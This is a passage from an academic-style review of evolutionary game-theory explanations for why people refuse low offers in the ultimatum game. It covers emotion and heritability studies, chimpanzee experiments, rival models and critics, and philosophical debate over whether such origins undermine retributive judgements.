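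In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that helps people control their impulses. Responders accepted more low offers, though they still judged them unfair. If refusing were an impulse that people normally hold back, disrupting this region should have made them refuse more often. People may instead need self-control to give up money for the sake of fairness.

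Other evidence suggests that emotion does play a part. In studies that Capraro reviews, responders refused more low offers under time pressure and fewer after a delay. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026), a review of 31 studies, reports that angry people and people in a bad mood refuse more unfair offers. But the review lists findings without combining them statistically, so it does not estimate how large these effects are.

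Buskens and colleagues measured responders' facial muscle and brain activity before they decided. Activity in the muscles used for frowning did not predict refusals. Among responders who generally valued other people's earnings, refusals were more common after a stronger brain response associated with unmet expectations. Anger may therefore be only part of how people react to an offer lower than they think they should get.

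### Twins, children and chimpanzees

Natural selection could have shaped how people respond to low offers only if people at some point differed in their responses for inherited reasons. Björn Wallace and colleagues looked for inherited differences among Swedish twins in *Heritability of Ultimatum Game Responder Behavior* (2007). Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in the offers they refuse, genes probably contribute to differences in what people refuse.

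Wallace and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explain more than 40% of the variation in responders' behaviour, and found only a modest role for the environment that twins share, such as their upbringing. The genetic effect could come from inherited variation in temper, patience or concern for others, rather than from genes specific to the ultimatum game. The estimate applies only to variation within one population, so it does not explain why societies differ.

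A trait can be heritable without having been useful. Selection tends to reduce genetic variation when one version of a trait is clearly best, but in the models discussed earlier, variation can persist whether or not rejecting low offers is beneficial. The twin study therefore rules out few of those models.

Güth and Kocher describe the evidence on children as mixed but generally pointing towards higher offers and fewer refusals with age. This suggests that experience matters, though development can also change behaviour without learning.

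Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, so if they also refused low offers, that would suggest the tendency is older than our species. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested this in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007), using choices like those in Falk and colleagues' experiment. One chimpanzee chose between two trays that divided ten raisins differently and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The other could either pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it.

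Chimpanzee responders accepted nearly every offer that included any raisins, and what else the proposer could have chosen made no clear difference. But to refuse, a chimpanzee had to leave the tray alone for a minute with food in view. Patricia Smith and Alan Silberberg ran a similar procedure with people in *Rational maximizing by humans in an ultimatum game* (2010). People refused unfair offers when refusing meant waiting one minute, but mostly accepted them when it meant waiting five. A minute may seem much longer to a hungry chimpanzee, so the experiment with chimpanzees may underestimate how much they mind unequal offers.

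In *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (2013), Darby Proctor and colleagues concluded instead that humans and chimpanzees have similar preferences about dividing rewards. Chimpanzees chose between a token that gave both animals equal rewards and one that gave the chooser more. They usually chose the selfish token if the partner had no say, but the equal one if the partner had to help exchange it. Young children did the same.

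Jensen, Call and Tomasello replied that the responders in Proctor's experiment never refused an unfair offer either. Neither study therefore shows that chimpanzees punish low offers. The two studies differ mainly in how proposers behaved. Proctor's chimpanzees may have been more generous because they needed a partner's help, but they could not have learned from refusals during the experiment that selfish choices would fail.

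### How the motives bear on the evolutionary explanations

The effect of the proposer's alternatives is hard to explain by spite in small groups. A refusal lowers the proposer's payoff by the same amount whether or not he could have offered more, so it improves the responder's relative position equally. Selection for spite alone would not make her more lenient with a proposer who had no choice. Spite does predict the very low refusal rate that Buskens and colleagues found in the impunity game.

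Commitment theory fits both results better. A reputation for refusing can change a proposer's behaviour only if he has something better to offer and loses money when he is refused. If anger evolved as a deterrent, we would expect people to excuse proposers who had no choice and to see little point in refusing when the proposer keeps his money. Commitment theory therefore does not depend on the private refusals that Yamagishi and colleagues found, since a responder known to refuse in the impunity game would deter nobody. At most, those refusals show that anger sometimes persists where it is useless.

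Xiao and Houser's results are harder to reconcile with the commitment explanation. If responders are satisfied with sending an angry message, proposers who know this have less reason to fear making a low offer. A defender of the commitment explanation could reply that complaints outside the laboratory often reach other people, who may then avoid the proposer or treat him worse. Responders could then accept the money without encouraging more low offers.

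In models of partner choice, refusing a low offer can be worthwhile even if it doesn't hurt the proposer. A simple habit of walking away from low offers should therefore carry over to the impunity game, as it seemed to in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiment but hardly did in that of Buskens and colleagues. The habit should also be just as strong when the proposer had no fairer option, since other partners might still offer more. To explain why the proposer's alternatives affect rejection, the theory has to add that people also judge how a partner is likely to behave in future, and that someone who passed up an equal split is a worse prospect than someone who could not offer one.

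Explanations based on noise are compatible with inherited variation among twins. But these models give each responder a single minimum acceptable offer, so they do not explain why her decision depends on who made the offer or what other offers were possible. A model could give responders different minimums for different situations, but mistakes alone would not explain why the minimum would be higher when the proposer had a fairer option.

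If the chimpanzee results hold up, they would favour mechanisms that depend on something more developed in humans, such as gossip about how people bargain, over mechanisms that depend on small groups or random mutation, which are not unique to humans. But chimpanzees rarely divide food by making offers, so they may have had few opportunities to evolve or learn a response to low ones.

*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* describes an experiment in which the average offer people expected determined which offers they found acceptable. This is difficult to explain if people inherit a fixed minimum acceptable offer, but they could inherit a tendency to resent getting less than is customary and learn the custom from those around them.

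## What the models can show about fairness and retribution

Most of the models describe a minimum acceptable offer and show how a habit of refusing anything smaller could spread or survive. This is simpler than resentment at getting less than is customary, which is close to what people ordinarily call a sense of fairness. Getting from the habit to the resentment requires a further argument, and critics have disputed almost every step of it.

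### From a habit to an emotion

O'Connor recommends a four-step method. A researcher chooses a psychological trait, finds out what behaviour it causes and when, uses models to explain how that behaviour could evolve, and then goes back to the evidence to correct the model. O'Connor's main example is guilt, which makes people apologise, accept punishment and make amends at their own expense.

The models of guilt use a repeated game in which two people can help or exploit each other, and sometimes exploit by mistake. Two well-meaning players who always retaliate can get stuck in a feud after a single error. An apology ends the feud, but only if cheats cannot apologise, be forgiven and cheat again. So the apology must be hard to fake, reduce the apologiser's payoff, or both. Reducing the payoff deters cheats because they take the loss again after every betrayal, while someone who goes on to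 cooperate for years recovers it.

Unlike anger and fear, guilt has no characteristic expression. We would expect it to have one if it had evolved mainly as a visible sign of good intentions. O'Connor therefore puts more weight on costly apologies than on such signs, and suggests that signs of remorse reduce how costly an apology has to be.

Anger at low offers does better on this test. It has a recognisable expression, and observers can pick out rejecters from photographs somewhat better than chance. But most models give each responder a single minimum acceptable offer, and a model of anger would have to let that minimum depend on the options the proposer had.

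High offers are harder to connect to a trait, because a proposer may offer half because she wants to share, follows a rule, or fears a refusal. In most of the models, high offers benefit proposers only because some responders refuse low ones, so these models explain caution at least as well as a concern for fairness. They do little to explain why people give money in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse.

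A model of behaviour does not require that its subjects have feelings. *Evolution and the social contract* (Skyrms, 2007) describes a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that reproduces less because it makes a poison, which kills other strains but not its own. In a well-stirred beaker the poisoners cannot spread, because a few of them do too little damage to their competitors. In a petri dish, where bacteria affect only their neighbours, a clump of them can take over. Like a responder who refuses a low offer, the bacteria lose something by making others worse off, but nobody would infer that they feel indignation.

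One response is to define the emotion by what it does. Some critics say that such simulations never specify what they explain. Volkov's *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* argues that they can explain emotions, understood in terms of their function. If anger is whatever state a low offer triggers and makes the responder refuse, then a model of refusals is also a model of anger. This closes the gap, though partly by definition. Spite or wounded pride could play the same role in the standard game, so the definition would have to include more about how anger works, such as responders not feeling it toward a proposer who had no choice.

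O'Connor adds that researchers must ask whether the pressures that shaped a trait were cultural, and whether people's solution to them was biological or cultural. Economists have argued over whether a dislike of inequality or a learned norm of equal division better explains what people do. Culture may also affect retribution. O'Connor notes that people in some societies seem to ignore intentions when they judge a wrong. If so, the leniency that students show towards proposers who had no choice may be a local custom rather than a universal feature of anger.

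### Behaviour, enforcement and moral language

In *Evolution of Moral Norms*, Harms and Skyrms (2007) say that an evolutionary explanation of a moral norm must account first for behaviour that conforms to it, then for the enforcement that makes it a norm and not merely a regularity, and finally for the language in which people judge one another.

High offers belong to the first stage. Several mechanisms can produce them, but Harms and Skyrms stress that the results for the ultimatum game show only what could evolve, since other starting points and patterns of mutation can lead to other outcomes. They add that small-scale societies play the game in many different ways, so a correct explanation probably has to include the other interactions from which people learned their norms.

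Refusals belong to the second stage only if people direct them at departures from an accepted practice. The survival of refusals in a model, as among Forber and Smead's spiteful players, is therefore not enough to show that the model has reached this stage.

Harms and Skyrms also point out that punishers give up less as punishment succeeds, while rewarders give up more as reward succeeds. In the mini-ultimatum game, if 1% of offers are low, a responder who refuses them gives up 0.01 units per game on average. If she instead rewarded every high offer with one unit, she would give up 0.99. This may be why punishment is more common than reward in nature. Many researchers call punishment altruistic when it lowers the punisher's own payoff but upholds a cooperative norm. Harms and Skyrms suggest that "righteous spite" would be a more candid term, since both the punisher and the punished lose.

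None of the ultimatum models includes the third stage. The players make offers and accept or refuse them, but never call an offer unfair. Harms and Skyrms propose starting to model that stage with models of signals.

### What anger contributes

Gale and colleagues give feelings a small role in their explanation. They compare refusing a low offer to tipping in a restaurant people will never visit again. They think this custom survives because the sums are small and the occasions rare, so there is little pressure against it, though people who tip may say it would be unfair to disappoint the waiter. They treat anger as a conditioned reflex, part of "how it feels to be a stimulus-response mechanism". A responder who refuses 10% of the sum may similarly explain her refusal by calling the offer unfair.

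One objection to theories that begin with a taste for fairness is that a theorist can justify almost any result by choosing a suitable notion of fairness, and that the theory still does not explain where that notion came from.

An experiment that Binmore and others reported in 1992 supports their view. After initial practice that steered different players towards different final demands, players simultaneously demanded shares of a sum. When the experimenters later asked what a fair claim would be, players typically gave an answer close to the demand on which play had settled. Since the experimenters had assigned the practice at random, the players' sense of fairness must have adjusted to their experience of the game.

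Judgements of fairness may still affect behaviour. Gale and colleagues call people's explanations of their behaviour an epiphenomenon, a by-product that has no effect, but they also allow that an explanation can become institutionalised and reinforce the behaviour.

Gale and colleagues write that reflexes such as anger survive because the behaviour they cause has evolutionary advantages. But refusing a low offer never has an advantage in their model, so any advantage must come from everyday bargaining. To explain anger, they therefore need something like the explanations based on commitment or partner choice.

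The two views still differ over what would happen if people refused low offers just as often but felt no anger. In the 1995 model, nothing would change, because proposers respond only to how often responders refuse. In Frank's theory of commitment, proposers recognise people who are prone to anger and treat them better. Without the anger, proposers could not tell who would refuse, so they would offer those people less, and refusing would no longer benefit the people who do it.

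The experiment with film clips of angry faces suggests that anger can make a threat to reject an offer more credible, though only when responders demanded more than half. The commitment view may therefore be right about how anger helps people get more than others expect to give, while ordinary refusals of low offers need no visible anger to be effective.

### Why a punitive motive might ignore the future

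Retribution means punishing someone because they did wrong, whether or not any good comes of it. An explanation that appeals to the later benefits of refusing an offer is compatible with retribution. The benefits explain why people have the retributive motive, but people who have it need not be thinking about those benefits. Similarly, parents do not usually love their children in order to have more descendants.

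On the commitment view, the motive works because it does not depend on future gain. Suppose a responder in the mini-ultimatum game refuses a low offer only when she expects to gain by it later. A proposer who knows this can safely offer her 1 if the encounter is private and they will not deal with each other again. If she would instead refuse the offer because it was unfair, a proposer who knows that will offer 2. She then earns more from such encounters than the calculating responder does, as long as fewer than half of proposers make the low offer anyway.

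A habit of the kind Gale and colleagues describe also ignores the future, but for a different reason. The responder refuses a low offer because it resembles offers that were worth refusing elsewhere, without working out whether this one is. Both views predict that people will punish when they have nothing to gain, so we cannot use the existence of retributive motives to decide which view is correct.

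The deterrence and habit accounts differ more over when the motive to punish should lapse. If the motive serves to deter low offers, it should lapse when the proposer had no choice, because punishment is then useless. If it is a habit, its strength should depend on how closely the situation resembles everyday bargaining. The two predictions often coincide, since most people who make a low offer in ordinary life could have offered more.

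Selection for spite would produce a different motive, because someone who wants only to lower another person's payoff need not think that person did wrong. Spite can also serve self-interest in the long run. Skyrms describes a model by Johnstone and Bshary in which animals that fight too hard harm themselves, and harm their opponents more, but gain a reputation that helps them win later contests. He recommends looking at such behaviour both within a single contest, where it is spiteful, and over a lifetime, where it benefits the animal.

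In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber start from fairness instead of punishment. They argue that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners in cooperation. People who offered too little lost their partners, and people who offered too much let their partners exploit them. The best policy was to share costs and benefits impartially, and Baumard and his co-authors think people evolved a sense of fairness that leads them to do so.

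This account gives retribution a secondary role. Leaving an unfair partner is usually enough, so people did not need to evolve a special willingness to punish even when it leaves them worse off. When they do punish, they are trying to restore a balance the wrongdoer upset. That would explain why people care more about the size of the wrong and compensating the victim than about deterring others.

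A refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, which restores a kind of balance. In the impunity game, where the proposer keeps his share regardless, refusing would increase the imbalance. The account therefore predicts, as the commitment view does, that refusals should be rare there, and Buskens and colleagues found that they were. The two accounts would make different predictions about a responder who could choose between getting compensation and making the proposer lose money, but the ultimatum game does not offer that choice.

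Binmore also treats fairness as mutually beneficial, because he thinks fairness norms evolved to help people agree on one of many efficient arrangements. His account allows customs to differ more than partner choice does, since any division can serve this purpose if everyone expects it. Partner choice favours equal division only when people have equally good alternatives.

### Did our ancestors play this game?

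Much of the early criticism of Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) was that its models were far removed from human history. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the strategies were heritable, through genes or through learning. The Swedish twin study has since found inherited differences in how responders behave, but it cannot show whether such differences existed in the past or what made them spread.

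They also doubted that our ancestors played these games. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has no reputation to maintain, but people who lived in small bands would almost never have met only once. This is a serious problem for any model that treats the anonymous game as the setting in which people evolved, but much less of a problem for models of reputation or repeated bargaining.

Barrett and colleagues also objected to equating a sense of justice with a disposition to divide equally. Many people think that someone who needs a resource more, or who did more to produce it, should get a larger share. Such questions don't arise in the ultimatum game when players divide money that neither has earned, as they typically do. A model that explains equal offers in the game therefore explains only how people divide money when there is no reason to favour either side, which is a small part of what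 they believe about justice.

Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, argues that bargaining could begin only after stronger animals had stopped taking what they wanted. He suggests that alliances made this possible. Two animals with strengths of 4 and 3 would each lose to a rival with a strength of 6, but together they can drive the rival off. They then have something to divide, and the stronger must leave the weaker enough to make the alliance worthwhile. Their rival can look for an ally too, so larger coalitions are likely to form.

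In such a group, others see what an animal accepts, and this affects who will team up with it later. Kitcher points out that this may favour accepting poor offers. Suppose each joint effort yields 10 units, and strong animals prefer undemanding partners. A weak animal that accepts 2 units from each effort and takes part in six gets 12 units, while one that insists on 5 and takes part in only two gets 10.

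In the models of commitment, by contrast, a reputation for accepting little only leads to worse offers, because proposers cannot choose whom to deal with. The same information about a responder can therefore favour either refusal or submission, depending on whether proposers can choose their responders. Kitcher's version is an objection to assuming that reputation always rewards toughness, but it is not yet a rival prediction because he did not work out its dynamics.

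D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, set out three standards for explanations of this kind. The game should represent situations that were common when the behaviour evolved. The result should be robust, meaning it holds under many different conditions. The explanation should also be flexible, meaning it works whether people inherit a strategy, copy it or reason their way to it.

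D'Arms and colleagues applied these standards to Skyrms's model of the game in which two players make simultaneous demands. In that model, a tendency to meet one's own type strongly favours players who demand half. With a correlation of 0.2 for every type, nearly all starting points led to equal division. They asked why greedy players, who get nothing when they meet each other, would seek each other out. When only players who demanded half favoured their own type, some populations again ended as a mixture of greedy and modest players. When greedy players also avoided each other, the set of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about two thirds.

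Those figures do not apply to the ultimatum game, but the question of who would seek out whom does. Going by the payoffs in the mini-ultimatum game, low-accept players who can recognise the other types would look for high-accept partners, with whom they earn 5, and avoid high-reject players, with whom they earn only 2. This could favour high-reject players, who would then meet mostly people who make high offers, while high-accept players would earn less because they would meet more low-accept players.

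The ultimatum models only partly meet the three standards. The responder's refusal ends the deal, so the models don't need a referee to confiscate the money, a feature of the demand game that D'Arms and colleagues and Kitcher both found unrealistic. But their results depend heavily on starting points and on mutation, so they are not very robust. They are also less flexible than they may seem, since the experiment in Beijing suggested that refusals that spread by imitation may not spread among people who try to increase their own earnings.

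In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), Francesco Guala questions whether costly punishment is common outside the laboratory. He accepts the narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure a psychological tendency under controlled conditions. But he finds no evidence in small egalitarian societies for the wide reading, that the experiments reproduce a mechanism that sustains cooperation in real societies. People there rely mostly on sanctions that place little burden on the punisher, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, or punish collectively and so share the burden. Larger societies have institutions that coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome.

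If Guala is right, laboratory experiments exaggerate how much people must give up to retaliate. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike an offer can usually walk away or complain to others, and they don't have to give up money to show their displeasure. Xiao and Houser's results fit this, since many of their responders wrote an angry message and took the money. But the rarity of observed punishment is weaker evidence against the ultimatum models than it seems, because in most of the models that sustain high offers, refusals almost disappear once the population reaches a stable state. The best evidence that the threat of refusal mattered would come from how people respond to the rare low offers.

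### Replies to the critics

Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution by imitation, which makes genetic inheritance a less pressing question. He also argued that the demand game has quite general significance for social exchange, and that evolutionary models explain observed behaviour better than theories of rational choice do. The last point is fair but limited, because an evolutionary model can fit observed behaviour better than a theory that predicts the smallest offer and still be wrong about how people came to refuse such offers.

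Others tried to show that the results were more robust than the critics believed. Alexander's *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (2000) answered D'Arms and colleagues with a model in which people bargain with their neighbours. Harms and Skyrms report that this model leads to equal division. Ernst's *Explaining the social contract* (2001) proposed simulating the population structures in which our ancestors lived. That would reduce the modeller's freedom to choose convenient assumptions if there is independent evidence about those structures.

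Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, addressed the related complaint that different games give different results and nobody has explained which of them models fairness. He defined a class of fairness games, each with an unfair outcome that self-interested players might reach and a fair outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. If a mechanism favours the fair outcome in every game in this class, that result does not depend on which of them is chosen.

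The definition places the ultimatum game in the class of games in which fairness may be at stake, but it doesn't determine which outcome is fair. Every division that uses up the whole sum is Pareto efficient, including the one that gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, so Ernst is wrong to write that the even split is the only Pareto efficient outcome of a bargaining game. The definition also gives no grounds for refusing an offer, since a refusal leaves both players worse off than either the even split or the 3–1 division would.

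Ernst suggests that a tendency to meet one's own type might be a mechanism that works across the whole class of games. It helps cooperation and equal division in other games, but it made almost no difference to the ultimatum game in Forber and Smead's simulations. So far, no single mechanism has met his standard.

### Refusing an offer and judging it wrong

Kitcher also raised an objection that would hold even if our ancestors had played exactly these games. A model may explain why people tend to act in a certain way without explaining why they have a special attitude toward those who don't. If a greedy player appears among people who divide equally, selection may remove him, but the model gives the others no reason to resent him more than any other competitor.

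The ultimatum game partly meets this objection, because responders react to what the proposer did. But someone can react to an action without judging it. O'Connor cites the philosopher Richard Joyce, who argues that full human morality requires the ability to think that someone ought not to have done something, or deserves punishment for it. A person who leaves a shop because the prices are high is reacting to the prices, but may not think the shopkeeper deserves to lose the sale.

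Harms and Skyrms try to bridge this gap with a signalling game from the philosopher David Lewis. One player sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both do well if the act suits the state. Each player may take either role, so a strategy combines one of four ways of sending with one of four ways of responding, which gives 16 strategies. Only two are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using one of them can resist rare newcomers who use any other strategy. In both, each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act. They differ only in which signal stands for which state.

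A signal in such a population both describes a situation and directs the receiver's response. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the sound means that there is danger and that other beavers should swim under the dam. Harms and Skyrms suggest that moral judgements also both describe and direct. If people evolved a way to detect those who break a cooperative convention, and a signal that led from detection to punishment, the signal might at first have passed between group members and later have become internal. It would be true when someone had broken the convention, and it would call for punishment without any calculation of costs and benefits.

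In the ultimatum game, such a signal would indicate that an offer is below what is customary and prompt the responder to refuse it. This fits the finding that people's expectations affect which offers they accept. Such a signal would also explain why retributive judgements seem to require action regardless of the consequences. Harms and Skyrms present the idea only as a beginning, and no one has yet shown that such a signal would evolve in a model of the ultimatum game.

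Experiments suggest that refusing an offer and judging it unfair are at least partly separate. The responders in Knoch's experiment judged offers unfair but accepted them. Some of Blount's responders refused low offers that a computer had chosen at random, so nobody had treated them badly. The strict rejecters who gave nothing as dictators may have judged others by a standard they did not apply to themselves, or they may have made no moral judgement. Croson and Konow's bystanders are better evidence of judgement, since they punished unkindness to other people and had no money at stake.

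Harms and Skyrms hope their account will avoid relativism, but it is hard to see how it could without an addition. If a moral judgement is true only when someone has broken the established convention, anyone who condemns the convention itself must be mistaken. Someone in a society where everyone makes and accepts low offers could not truly say that the offers were unfair. People do criticise their own customs in this way, so they must have come to use moral language for more than reporting violations.

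### Whether an evolutionary origin undermines retribution

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene argues that the origin of retributive convictions gives us a reason to distrust them. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, an essay from 2008, he draws on studies in which people chose punishments according to how outraged they were and paid little attention to deterrence. Evolution can explain this outrage, because outrage leads people to punish without working out whether punishing will be useful. The explanation does not depend on what anyone deserves, so we would feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not they do. Greene thinks it would be a strange coincidence if philosophers who defend retribution had discovered an independent moral truth that matched this feeling.

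Several of the ultimatum models seem to strengthen his argument. In the commitment models, anger at an offer helps the person who feels it, and it can support excessive demands as well as fair ones. In the noise models, people remain willing to refuse because refusing costs them almost nothing. None of these explanations requires that the proposer deserved to lose the money. Binmore's experiment also showed that people can come to regard quite different claims as fair, depending on their initial practice.

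But an argument of this kind depends on what actually caused a belief, and the models identify only possible causes. They also explain why people refuse offers more directly than why people believe someone deserves a penalty. The critics' objections therefore apply to Greene's use of evolution too. Unless the models can show how people's sense of justice arose, they cannot by themselves establish that it came from a process unrelated to justice.

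A defender of retribution can also reply that Greene's argument would undermine more than retribution. O'Connor reports that most theorists trace caring feelings to kin selection, in which genes spread by helping relatives who carry them. That explanation involves no claim about whether suffering is really bad. If such an origin discredits a conviction, it should also discredit the concern for others' welfare on which the case for punishing only to deter depends. Greene needs a reason to treat the two differently. He can say that outrage is more automatic and less open to reflection, but that objection rests mainly on how people now reach their judgements, not on how their feelings evolved.

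Shaun Nichols offers a different defence in *Brute Retributivism* (2013). He argues that the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment is a basic moral commitment, which people do not infer from any other belief. Explaining where it came from therefore does not remove a premise that supported it. This defence works best if retributive norms need not be objective truths independent of what people care about. Anyone who thinks they are objective still has to explain how evolution could have led people to them.

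The evolutionary origin of punitive feelings may give people good reason to keep them, if the feelings helped to sustain fair division. This would not support what retributivists claim, because it would justify the feelings by their effects, and only where they still have those effects. Guala's evidence about shared enforcement and sanctions that place little burden on the punisher suggests that many societies sustain cooperation without much retaliation by individuals at a loss to themselves.

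Baumard, André and Sperber's account is more favourable to judgements of fairness. If people evolved to track impartial ways of sharing the gains from cooperation, and fairness consists in sharing them impartially, then evolution would tend to make their judgements correct. But no evolutionary model can establish that fairness consists in impartial sharing. Partner choice can also produce divisions that many people would call unfair.

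Skyrms avoids drawing moral conclusions. He says that evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do", that existing social arrangements are not altogether admirable, and that we can try to change them. He also suspects that researchers prefer the pleasant side of human nature, having found 1,570 search results for the evolution of altruism and 32 for the evolution of spite. D'Arms and colleagues similarly worried that models of justice escaped close scrutiny because their conclusions were so agreeable. Studying retribution helps guard against this bias, because the same willingness to accept a loss in order to impose one on someone else can uphold an equal split, support an excessive demand or prolong a feud.
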